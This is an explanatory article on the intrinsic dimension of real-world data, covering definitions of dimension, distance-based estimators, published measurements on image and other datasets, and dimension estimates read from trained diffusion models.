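# The intrinsic dimension of real-world data and what it implies for learning deep generative models

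## Intrinsic dimension and what it means to learn a distribution

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset, d, is the number of variables needed to describe its points locally. It is usually much smaller than the ambient dimension, D, which is the number of coordinates used to record each point. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has an ambient dimension of 150,528. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that published measurements of d for collections of photographs such as ImageNet are orders of magnitude below D. The gap matters for deep generative models, the neural networks that produce new images, sounds or text after training on examples, because the number of examples such a model needs can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

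Suppose a camera on a tripod photographs a teapot on a turntable, and only the angle of the turntable and the brightness of the lamp change. Every photograph still consists of 150,528 numbers, but two are enough to identify it, so d = 2. The set of all possible photographs is a surface shaped roughly like a cylinder, because the angle returns to its start after a full turn while the brightness runs from a minimum to a maximum. The surface is curved, so averaging two photographs from different angles, pixel by pixel, produces a double exposure that the camera could never have taken. If a plain round vase replaces the teapot, d drops to 1, because turning the vase doesn't change the picture and d counts only the ways the photographs themselves vary.

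### Manifolds, normal directions and reach

A d-dimensional manifold is a curved set that looks like flat d-dimensional space up close, so d coordinates describe it around each of its points. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) uses the unit sphere as an example. Near the north pole, the two horizontal coordinates determine the height through x₃ = √(1 − x₁² − x₂²), so the sphere has d = 2 although it sits in a space with D = 3.

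At each point, a manifold has a tangent space, the flat d-dimensional space that touches the manifold there and fits it best. Directions within this space are called tangent directions, and the D − d directions at right angles to them are called normal directions. For the teapot, the tangent directions are the changes in the pixels when the turntable turns slightly and when the lamp brightens slightly. The other 150,526 directions are normal, and a step along almost any of them adds what looks like static to the image.

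The reach of a manifold is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. Cholaquidis, Cuevas and Pateiro-Lopez (2024), in *On consistent estimation of dimension values*, take the notion from a 1959 paper by Herbert Federer. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point of the circle. Two parallel sheets 0.1 apart have reach 0.05, even though both are flat. A manifold with a sharp crease has reach zero.

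Some limit of this kind is needed for "the dimension of the data" to mean anything. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a curve can be drawn through all the points of any finite dataset, and that the points themselves form a set of dimension 0. A lower bound on the reach rules out such answers by limiting how sharply the manifold can bend. The smaller the reach allowed, the more likely the estimated dimension is to be wrong. They conclude that intrinsic dimension is a property of the support of the underlying distribution (the smallest closed set that carries all the probability), not of the dataset. Estimating d therefore always involves inference about points that were not sampled.

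A distribution supported on a lower-dimensional manifold has no density in the usual sense, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues stress. An ordinary density gives the probability of a region as an integral over the region's D-dimensional volume. But a surface has no volume in three-dimensional space, and the set of teapot photographs likewise has no volume in D-dimensional space. Any ordinary density therefore integrates to zero over the photographs, whereas the true distribution gives them probability 1. The distribution can still have a density relative to area along the surface (in general, d-dimensional volume), which for the teapot describes how often each combination of angle and brightness occurs. A model that assumes an ordinary density in all D dimensions makes a false assumption about such data.

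### Three definitions of dimension

The Minkowski dimension of a set is the limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε goes to zero, where N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of diameter ε that cover the set. For small ε, halving ε roughly doubles the number of balls for a curve and quadruples it for a surface.

The pointwise dimension at a point x is the limit d of log μ(B(x, r)) / log r as r goes to zero, where μ(B(x, r)) is the probability of the ball of radius r around x. The probability of a small ball therefore grows like r to the power d. Because d can differ from point to point, this is a definition of local intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, credit it to Young (1982) and show that the common nearest-neighbour estimators target this quantity.

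The Wasserstein dimension is defined by counting balls, like the Minkowski dimension, except that the balls may leave a small share of the probability uncovered, as long as this share shrinks to zero with ε. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, define an upper and a lower version, which differ in how fast the uncovered share must shrink. They chose the name because these dimensions govern how quickly a growing sample approaches its distribution in Wasserstein distance, a measure of error explained below.

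For a distribution with a density along a compact smooth manifold, all of these definitions normally return the same d. (Weed and Bach's theorem needs d to be at least 2 when error means average distance.) Off manifolds they can disagree. Suppose a distribution puts probability 1/2 on one point of a D-dimensional cube, 1/4 on a second, 1/8 on a third, and so on, with the points chosen to come arbitrarily close to every place in the cube. The support is then the whole cube and has Minkowski dimension D. Yet ten balls cover more than 99.9% of the probability, and both the pointwise dimension at the chosen points and the lower Wasserstein dimension are 0. Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, regard this as the main defect of the Minkowski dimension, because it can be large for a distribution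 spread everywhere even if nearly all of the mass is in a few places. *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models* (2024) makes the same criticism.

The Wasserstein dimension only partly solves this problem. Suppose that 99.9% of the probability lies on a curve and the other 0.1% is spread evenly through the cube. The Wasserstein dimension is then also D, because the share of probability one may ignore eventually falls below 0.1%. But a few hundred examples would most likely all lie on the curve and look one-dimensional.

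### Dimension depends on the scale

Every definition above takes a limit as distances go to zero, which is useless for digital data because the dimension in that limit is always 0. Pixel values are whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, so two different pictures differ by at least one grey level in at least one pixel, and a small enough ball around a picture contains no other picture. This is true of any dataset of digital pictures and of the full set of possible pictures, which is finite.

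At a somewhat coarser scale, the camera's sensor noise dominates. Each pixel's reading varies slightly and independently of the others, so repeated photographs of an unchanged teapot scatter in all D directions. *On the Estimation of Pointwise Dimension* (2013) gives the general result that a distribution with an ordinary density in N-dimensional space has pointwise dimension N. Under the strict definition, adding full-dimensional noise to data on a surface, however faint the noise, raises d from 2 to D.

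The turntable and the lamp become the main reasons why two pictures differ only at distances well above the noise. At still larger distances, the estimate can go wrong again because a bent surface takes up more dimensions than a flat one. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, write that in real data, measurement error typically makes the estimate very large at small scales, curvature and topology may inflate it at large scales, and there is a useful range in between.

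Simulations show which distances between neighbours give useful estimates. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) adds noise to 50,000 points from a two-dimensional distribution. The estimated dimension is 2.85 when those distances are about as large as the noise, and it falls and levels off near the correct value of 2 as they grow.

When data are noisy, a larger sample can make an estimate of intrinsic dimension worse. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) gives an example with TWO-NN, an estimator that uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The test data fill a five-dimensional cube inside a space of 100 features, with noise of standard deviation 0.005 in every feature. Without noise, the estimate approaches 5 from below as the sample grows, but with noise it climbs,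 reaching 9.5 at 100,000 points. Rough arithmetic explains why, if the cube has side 1. Across 100 features, the noise pushes two points about 0.07 apart, which is also about the distance between nearest neighbours among 100,000 points in a five-dimensional cube, so the larger sample brings the measured distances down to the scale of the noise. A correction that models the noise recovers the 5 to within a few per cent, as long as the sampled distances include a range between the scale of the noise and that of the geometric distortions. When the noise is doubled, no such range remains and the correction fails.

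Most local estimators fix the number of neighbours rather than the distance to them, according to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), so d is often reported without the distance at which it holds. Still, the value of d at intermediate scales is the relevant one for learning from limited data, because Weed and Bach prove that a distribution within a small distance of a d-dimensional set behaves as d-dimensional until the sample becomes exponentially large in d.

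### Versions of the manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that high-dimensional real-world data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension d is much smaller than the dimension D of the data space. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues find this idea, which is older than its name, behind Boltzmann machines, 1985 networks meant to learn the constraints in complex data, and behind some of the first autoencoders, 1991 networks that compress data through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. Schulte and Rügamer cite Tenenbaum and colleagues (2000) and Fefferman and colleagues (2016) for the hypothesis itself, and add that its validity is still debated.

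People disagree about the manifold hypothesis partly because they mean different things by it. The strictest version puts all the probability exactly on one manifold. Sensor noise alone makes this false for photographs, as its defenders know. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues keep it as a first step because it makes the mathematics tractable and still explains much of what models do in practice. A looser version requires only that most of the probability lie close to a manifold. In that version, d is meaningful only at distances larger than the typical distance from the manifold, for the reasons above.

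Other versions of the manifold hypothesis allow more than one manifold. Photographs of a teapot and photographs of a bicycle, for example, form separate surfaces with no path of valid photographs between them. If the bicycle's front wheel can also turn, its surface has three dimensions, while the teapot's has two. This is the union-of-manifolds hypothesis, and image datasets offer some evidence for it because estimates of d differ from class to class. A single estimate for the whole dataset hides these differences, and the usual definitions of dimension for a whole set give the dimension of the highest-dimensional piece.

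The pieces may also touch. If the teapot's lamp fades to black, every turntable angle gives the same black picture, and the cylinder closes up into a cone. No neighbourhood of the cone's tip looks like a flat plane, so the whole is no longer a smooth manifold. It is a stratified set, which means it splits into manifolds of different dimensions that fit together, in this case a two-dimensional side and a zero-dimensional tip. The set of real images probably has many such places, wherever an object shrinks out of sight or passes behind another, but no one can tell how many from a single estimate of d.

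### How generative models produce samples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces an image by passing a short list of random numbers through a network called the generator. A second network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while training adjusts the generator so that the second network misclassifies its images as real. If the list has fewer than D entries, as it usually does, the possible outputs form a low-dimensional set even before training.

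A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder to compress each image, with some randomness, into a short vector, and a decoder to rebuild the image from that vector. To generate an image, one draws a vector from a fixed simple distribution and decodes it. In the standard version for continuous data, the decoder outputs only the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and the noise around that mean spreads the model's probability through all D dimensions.

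Normalizing flows transform D random numbers into an image with an invertible network, keeping D dimensions throughout. The inverse network f maps an image x back to noise, so the density of x follows from the change-of-variables formula, p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det ∇f(x)|. Here p_Z is the density of the random numbers, and the determinant measures how much f stretches or shrinks volume near x. Because the network is invertible, it cannot flatten its D-dimensional input onto a lower-dimensional surface.

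A diffusion model trains on images with Gaussian noise of many strengths added to them. For each strength, a network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. The score points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps that follow the learned score. The added noise runs in all D directions, so the noisy images have an ordinary density even when the clean ones do not. As the noise approaches zero, this density can become very sharp around the data, so practical samplers stop slightly before the noise reaches zero to keep the calculation stable.

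Autoregressive models generate their output one coordinate at a time, drawing each pixel value or word from a probability distribution that depends on everything generated so far. Most large language models work this way.

### What counts as learning

Learning a distribution from n examples means producing a model whose samples follow nearly the same distribution, which requires a measure of how close two distributions are. The usual choice in statistics is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities. It works badly on manifolds. For example, if the true distribution is uniform on one line segment and the model is uniform on a parallel segment a distance δ away, the divergence is infinite for every δ above zero, so it doesn't distinguish a model that is nearly right from one that is far off.

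The Wasserstein distance registers the difference. Picture one distribution as a pile of dirt and the other as the shape the pile should take; the distance is the least average distance over which one must move the dirt. In symbols,

W₁(μ, ν) = inf E‖X − Y‖,

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a random point X from μ with a random point Y from ν. For the two segments it equals δ. A more general version, W_p, averages the p-th power of the distance moved and then takes the p-th root, which penalises long hauls more heavily.

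A small Wasserstein error does not rule out memorisation, the generation of copies or near copies of training examples. A program that stores its n training images and returns one of them at random never produces a new image. Its distribution is the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each training image. On any bounded set of images, the Wasserstein distance from the empirical distribution to the true one still goes to zero as n grows.

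Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to bring the error below a given level. For the program that stores its images, the error with n examples falls roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. This factor is 4 for the teapot and about a billion for d = 30. If the exponent depended on D = 150,528 instead of d, the factor would have more than 45,000 digits.

A distribution can be called "learnable" in three senses. In the weakest sense, some procedure with unlimited computing time reaches the desired error from n examples. Sample complexity concerns only this sense. In a stronger sense, some procedure does so in a feasible number of steps. This can be impossible even when the examples determine the distribution, much as a long encrypted message can determine its plaintext without being easy to read. Practitioners want to know whether the training they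 actually run reaches the desired error, with a particular network, a particular loss and stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent changes the network's weights a little at a time to lower the loss, and in general it isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

Theorems often settle the first question and leave the others open. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues analyse most models assuming infinite data, networks that can represent any continuous function, and perfect optimisation. They do so because a model that fails under these conditions will also fail under real ones, but success under them is only weak evidence of success in practice. Chakraborty and colleagues work with finite data and prove that a diffusion model's error shrinks at a rate whose exponent depends on a version of the Wasserstein dimension and not on D. However, their theorem assumes that training finds the exact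 minimum of the loss, and it allows the number of network weights to grow as a power of n with D in the exponent.

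## Estimates from distances between data points

The variables underlying a collection of photographs are unknown, so researchers estimate d from where the photographs lie in pixel space. Most estimators need only the distances between data points. The distance between two photographs is normally the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

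The method relies on the volume law behind the pointwise dimension, that the probability of a small ball of radius r grows like r^d. If n points lie on a d-dimensional manifold, a small ball of radius r around a point x contains about n · f(x) · V · r^d of them, where f(x) is the density along the manifold at x and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the number of points by about 2^d, or 1,024 on a ten-dimensional manifold.

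The density f(x) is unknown, but it cancels when we compare two balls around the same point. Suppose the point's tenth-nearest neighbour is at distance r₁ and its twentieth is at distance r₂. The ball of radius r₂ holds twice as many neighbours as the ball of radius r₁, so (r₂/r₁)^d is about 2, and d is about log 2 / log(r₂/r₁). Averaging this estimate over the data points gives the manifold-adaptive dimension estimator (MADA), which Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux attribute to Farahmand and colleagues (2007). For the teapot photographs, with d = 2, the radius grows by 41% between the tenth neighbour and the twentieth. At d = 30 it grows by only 2.3%, so the estimate depends on very small differences between distances.

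### The Levina–Bickel estimator

MADA uses two of the distances around each point and ignores the others. In 2004, Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, put all of them to use. Write T_j for the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and consider the ball that just reaches neighbour k, which has k − 1 neighbours inside it. If the manifold is nearly flat within the ball and the density nearly constant, each of these neighbours lies within distance t of x with probability (t/T_k)^d. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of d that makes the observed distances most probable. The logarithm of their joint probability density is

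(k − 1) log d + (d − 1) Σ log T_j − (k − 1) d log T_k,

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹.

Levina and Bickel derive the same formula by treating the number of points in an expanding ball as a Poisson process, a standard model of random counts.

If k = 3 and the neighbours are at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the two logarithms are log(1.0/0.8) ≈ 0.223 and log(1.0/0.9) ≈ 0.105. Their mean is 0.164, so the estimate is 1/0.164 ≈ 6.1. Neighbours at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 give an estimate of 1.9. The estimate is higher when the neighbours are crowded near the edge of the ball, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its edge.

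A single point gives a poor estimate. Even with ideal data, the formula overestimates the dimension on average by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is 2 at k = 3. Levina and Bickel note that dividing the sum by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes this bias, which would change the 6.1 to 3.0. The estimate would still have random scatter, with a standard deviation of about d/√(k − 3), which is roughly a quarter of d at k = 20 and infinite at k = 3.

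Averaging over many points reduces the scatter. Levina and Bickel take the ordinary mean of the estimates at all the points, while David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2005 to average the reciprocals and then invert the result. For the two points above, the ordinary mean of 6.1 and 1.9 is 4.0, whereas the mean of the reciprocals is 0.345, which gives 2.9. The second method is equivalent to pooling every logarithm from every point, and it gives the maximum likelihood estimate if all points share one d and the distance ratios are independent. It also has almost no small-k bias, since under ideal conditions each logarithm has an expected value of 1/d. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this method in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* for the best-known measurements of image datasets.

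### TwoNN

TwoNN, the two-neighbour estimator also written TWO-NN, goes to the smallest possible neighbourhood. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced it to limit the effects of curvature and uneven density, which matter less in a small ball than in a large one. For each point, it takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of the distances to the second-nearest and the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour falls at random inside the ball that reaches the second, so the volume law gives

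P(ratio > μ) = μ^(−d).

On a two-dimensional surface, a quarter of the points should have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, only about one point in 1,000 should.

To estimate d, one sorts the ratios from smallest to largest and assigns the i-th the empirical cumulative probability F = i/n. Taking logarithms of the formula gives −log(1 − F) = d · log μ, so a plot of −log(1 − F) against log μ should be a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of the ratios when fitting the line, because a few extreme values can change the slope drastically. In one test with 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, leaving them out changed the estimate from 6 to 22.

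Besides the line fit, the R package presented in *intRinsic* (2021) offers a Bayesian fit and maximum likelihood, which is the default. The maximum likelihood estimate is n / Σ log μ, which is exactly the Levina–Bickel formula at k = 2 with the MacKay–Ghahramani average. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator therefore rest on the same theory of distances. When they give different estimates for a dataset, it is because they use distances at different scales or treat extreme ratios differently.

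Using such a small neighbourhood makes the estimate sensitive to noise, as described earlier. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate on random subsets of the data, where neighbours are farther apart, and look for a range of subset sizes over which it stays constant. They tried this on 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with 784 pixels each. The estimate levelled off at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images and was higher for the full set, which they attributed to noise. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* generalises the ratio to more distant neighbours, which allows the scale to be changed without discarding data.

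### Local principal component analysis

Local principal component analysis (local PCA) instead relies on the fact that a manifold nearly coincides with its tangent space close to a point. The method computes the covariance matrix of a point's K nearest neighbours. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which the neighbours vary independently, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. For the teapot, two eigenvalues should be large, one for the turntable and one for the lamp, and the rest should be close to zero. The number of large eigenvalues estimates d at that point, and its average over points estimates d for the whole dataset. The corresponding eigenvectors also estimate the tangent directions, which distance ratios cannot provide.

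Local PCA estimates dimension by counting large eigenvalues, and the result can be very sensitive to the threshold for "large". Fukunaga and Olsen, who proposed the method in 1971, counted every eigenvalue above 5% of the largest. Binnie and colleagues list several alternatives, including stopping where one eigenvalue is many times larger than the next, keeping enough eigenvalues to explain a chosen share of the total variance, and keeping only those above the mean. Noise and curvature both raise eigenvalues that would otherwise be zero, and in pixel space this can happen in thousands of directions. The estimate is also limited by the number of neighbours, since a point and its K neighbours span at most K dimensions. Local PCA with 20 neighbours can therefore never give an estimate above 20.

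### Measurements of seven image datasets

Pope and colleagues applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to the raw pixels of seven image collections. They measured each whole dataset, with all classes together, and do not state a sample size for each estimate. The standard training sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain 60,000, 50,000 and about 1.28 million images. For very large datasets, they evaluated the formula only at randomly selected images but searched the full dataset for those images' neighbours. This saves computing time without changing the distances to the neighbours.

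| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

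All of these estimates are far below the number of pixel values per image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for ImageNet. The order of the datasets is nearly the same for every k, although CelebA overtakes CIFAR-100 between k = 5 and k = 10. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimate than CIFAR-10 even though it has ten times as many classes. This can happen because the estimator measures how many independent ways images vary near a given image, not how many separate groups they form.

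The rise from left to right may come largely from how the estimates were computed. Pope and colleagues expect larger neighbourhoods to give higher estimates, but most of the rise follows an arithmetic pattern. Dividing each entry by (k − 2)/(k − 1) turns the CIFAR-10 row into 26, 28, 28 and 27, and the ImageNet row into 52, 51, 48 and 45. Their estimates for 10,000 artificial images show the same pattern. It would arise if the computation combined Levina and Bickel's k − 2 with the MacKay–Ghahramani average, which does not need that correction, although the formula printed in the paper has k − 1. If so, the k = 3 estimates are about half what they should be, and the often-quoted range of 26 to 43 for ImageNet should be nearer 45 to 52. CelebA fits the pattern less well, since its corrected values still rise from 18 to 27.

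The estimates also depend on the version of the dataset. Pope and colleagues obtained averages between 15 and 22 when they reduced ImageNet to 32 by 32 pixels and used only two classes at a time, compared with 26 to 38 for the whole dataset at similar values of k. The smaller version had lower resolution, fewer classes and fewer images, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference lowered the estimate.

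Other estimators gave very different results on the same images. For CIFAR-10, where the Levina–Bickel estimator gives 21 at k = 5, Pope and colleagues obtained 11 from TwoNN and 96 from GeoMLE, a 2019 method that fits a curve to Levina–Bickel estimates at several neighbourhood sizes to correct for curvature and uneven density. A fourth method, run on a random sample of 10,000 images, gave 7. It links each image to its nearest neighbours, measures distances along these links, and compares their distribution with the one on spheres of known dimension. For MNIST, Levina–Bickel gave 11, TwoNN 15, GeoMLE 25 and the fourth method 7. TwoNN therefore gave handwritten digits a higher dimension than colour photographs, which seems implausible.

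Pope and colleagues kept the Levina–Bickel estimator because it was the most accurate on artificial images whose dimension they could limit. They attribute part of GeoMLE's overestimate to its use of the ordinary mean instead of averaging reciprocals. They do not explain the low TwoNN figures. Near-duplicate photographs are one possible cause. An image with an almost identical copy in the dataset has a tiny r₁ and therefore a very large ratio, which lowers the slope of the fitted line.

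The disagreement hardly affects the conclusion that d is much smaller than D, because even 96 is far below 3,072. But it greatly affects sample complexity. If the error falls as n^(−1/d), halving it takes 128 times as many examples at d = 7 and about 8 × 10²⁸ times as many at d = 96.

### Eight estimators on faces, digits and speech

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators on three smaller datasets. The first consists of 698 grey-scale pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels, and the second of 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1, both used as raw pixels. The third contains 6,240 recordings of people saying letters of the alphabet, each reduced without a neural network to 616 numbers that describe its frequencies. For the estimators that need a neighbourhood size, they chose a range of sizes in which the estimate changed least.

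Four of the eight estimators are new here. TLE, short for "tight localities", extends the Levina–Bickel idea by also using the distances between neighbours. CA-PCA is local PCA with a correction for curvature. DANCo compares the distances and angles in each neighbourhood with those in simulated balls of every candidate dimension and picks the dimension that matches best.

The Wasserstein estimator starts from the error of the empirical distribution instead of from neighbourhoods. It draws two separate samples of size m and two of a larger size αm, and measures the Wasserstein distance within each pair. If that distance shrinks as n^(−1/d), then

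d = log α / (log W_m − log W_αm),

where W_m and W_αm are the distances between the two smaller samples and between the two larger ones.

| Estimator | Faces (n = 698) | Digit 1 (n = 6,742) | Spoken letters (n = 6,240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3 | 8–11 | 16–22 |
| TwoNN | 3.5 | 13.0 | 9.1 |
| Wasserstein | 4.1 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| Levina–Bickel | 4.3 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| TLE | 4.7 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
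| MADA | 5.9 | 8.7 | 13.6 |
| Local PCA | 10.1 | 15.4 | 34.4 |
| CA-PCA | 25.7 | 84.7 | 54.2 |
| DANCo (from earlier studies) | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |

The expected value for the faces is based on how the pictures were made: the camera could move in two directions and the light in one. The expected ranges for the digits and the spoken letters are earlier estimates, so DANCo's results falling inside both ranges shows only that it agrees with other estimators. The figures in DANCo's row also come from implementations with extra shortcuts. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran the method without these shortcuts, it often returned values close to the ambient dimension.

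The two PCA methods did very well on simulated manifolds but badly on the three real datasets. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suspect that real data with hundreds or thousands of coordinates produce many small nonzero eigenvalues, which together mislead both methods. CA-PCA, which corrects for curvature, did worse than plain local PCA on all three datasets, so the correction evidently doesn't help with this problem.

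TwoNN gives the lowest of the eight estimates for the faces and the spoken letters but the third-highest for the digits, so no constant correction could make it agree with the others. The Levina–Bickel, TLE, MADA and Wasserstein estimates stay within two units of one another on every dataset, but the first three use the same volume law, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Wasserstein estimator measures how quickly a growing sample approaches the distribution it is drawn from, so its results bear most directly on learning. Its estimate of 13.4 for the spoken letters would mean that a program that stores its examples needs about 11,000 times as many to halve its error, provided the trend continues beyond the sample sizes tested.

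Repeated measurements with the same estimator agree well, so sloppy computation is not the problem. Levina and Bickel had obtained 4.3 for the 698 faces, averaging over k from 10 to 20, and Facco and colleagues had obtained 3.5 with TwoNN on a version with 598 images. A single path has d = 1 however much it bends, but Levina and Bickel got 3.1 for 481 video frames of a hand rotating along one. They call this reasonable because it takes several reference views to represent all the poses, but that only explains how many flat directions the path bends through. The correlation dimension, an older method, counts the pairs of points closer than r and fits a slope to the growth of that count. On the same frames it gave either 3.9 or 19.7, depending on which stretch of the curve they used.

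### Molecules, medical images and text

A useful estimate may differ from the strict dimension. For example, a molecule of N atoms has 3N coordinates, three for each atom, and without fixed bond lengths it can move at least slightly in all 3N directions. An estimator with unlimited data should give 3N. Facco and colleagues argue that this number has no practical use, because most of the movements are tiny and a chemist wants to know how many large ones there are.

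They applied TwoNN to 9,512 snapshots from a simulation of a short piece of RNA in water, without any neural network. The estimate was about 9.5 when they measured distances between snapshots from the positions of the atoms, and about 8.5 when they used coordinates that capture the molecule's slowest motions. The similar results from such different distances make it more credible that the estimates reflect a property of the molecule. However, both estimates were still rising slowly as the number of snapshots grew, so neither had converged.

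In *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that radiological images generally have a lower intrinsic dimension than natural photographs but are harder to learn from. They conclude that the features of radiological datasets are more complex in ways that intrinsic dimension does not capture. A low estimate therefore does not guarantee that a network will need few examples, at least across different kinds of images.

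Text lacks a natural distance. If every word gets its own coordinate, any two different words are equally far apart, and the ratios behind these estimators carry little information. The usual remedy is to turn the text into vectors with a neural network and measure distances between those. Binnie and colleagues cite a proposal to use intrinsic dimension to tell human writing from AI writing. An estimate made from a network's vectors depends on the network as well as the text, so it is not comparable with the pixel-based figures for images. Using a network's vectors can change the estimate considerably for images too. Pope and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ansuini and colleagues in which the intrinsic dimension of a network's internal representation of the same images fell in its later layers.

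## Estimates read from trained generative models

Distance-based estimators use only the recorded examples. A trained generative model also assigns probability to images between those examples that nobody has photographed. If a model reproduced the distribution of the teapot photographs exactly, its samples would fill the same two-dimensional surface, so its weights would determine that d = 2.

The intrinsic dimension d can be estimated from how a diffusion model denoises. Given a noisy photograph, the network has to remove pixel changes that no real photograph would show and keep those that turning the turntable or brightening the lamp could have caused. It therefore has to leave changes along two of the 150,528 directions in pixel space and remove them along the rest, so counting the directions it leaves alone gives d.

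### A flat example

Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, with variance λ_i along axis i for each of the D axes. If d of the variances are positive and the rest are zero, the data lie on a flat d-dimensional manifold. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every coordinate gives another Gaussian, with variance λ_i + σ² along axis i. Its log density is

log p_σ(x) = −½ Σ [ x_i² / (λ_i + σ²) + log(λ_i + σ²) ] + constant,

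and its gradient, the score, has the components

s_i(x) = −x_i / (λ_i + σ²).

The score pulls every point back towards the centre, and for a given displacement it pulls hardest along the axes on which the data do not vary. With σ = 0.1, a displacement of 0.1 produces a pull of about 0.1 along an axis with λ_i = 1 and a pull of 10 along an axis with λ_i = 0.

At the centre, x = 0 and only the logarithms remain. Their derivative with respect to log σ is −Σ σ²/(λ_i + σ²). Adding D, which is 1 for each axis, gives

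D + ∂ log p_σ(0) / ∂ log σ = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + σ²).

Each axis contributes λ_i/(λ_i + σ²), a number between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the standard deviation of the data along the axis, √λ_i, is much larger than σ, ½ if the two are equal, and close to 0 if √λ_i is much smaller. The sum is therefore a soft count of the directions in which the data spread further than the noise. The best possible denoiser keeps this same fraction of each noisy coordinate, so the sum also counts the directions that denoising leaves nearly unchanged.

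Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, use a Gaussian with ten axes as a test. Three axes have variance 0.0001, three have variance 1 and four have variance 1,000, so the standard deviations are 0.01, 1 and about 32. The formula gives these contributions:

| Noise σ | Three thin axes | Three middle axes | Four wide axes | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
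| 0.001 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 9.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 2.97 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| 6.2 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When Kamkari and colleagues trained a diffusion model on samples from this distribution, its estimates also levelled off at 7 and again at 4.

These levels exist only because the variances fall into well-separated groups. If there were very many axes and the standard deviation along axis i were 1/i, the estimate would be about 15 at σ = 0.1 and about 157 at σ = 0.01, and neither would be more correct.

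### The normal-bundle estimator

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, count the directions in which the score is large. Their method, which later papers call the normal-bundle estimator, starts from one data point and a small noise level. It makes 4D noisy copies of the point, runs the trained network on each to get a score vector, and stacks the vectors into a matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds D perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the vectors extend along each. The method sorts these D strengths, called singular values, from largest to smallest and finds the largest drop between consecutive values. The values before the drop belong to normal directions, and the number of values after it is the estimate of d.

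In the ten-axis example at σ = 0.1, score vectors around the centre have a typical size of 9.9 along each thin axis, 0.1 along each middle axis and 0.0001 along each wide axis. The largest drop comes after the third singular value, so the estimated dimension is 10 − 3 = 7. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that, as the noise vanishes, the score near a curved manifold points at the nearest point on it. The same count therefore works for curved manifolds if the network has learned the score accurately.

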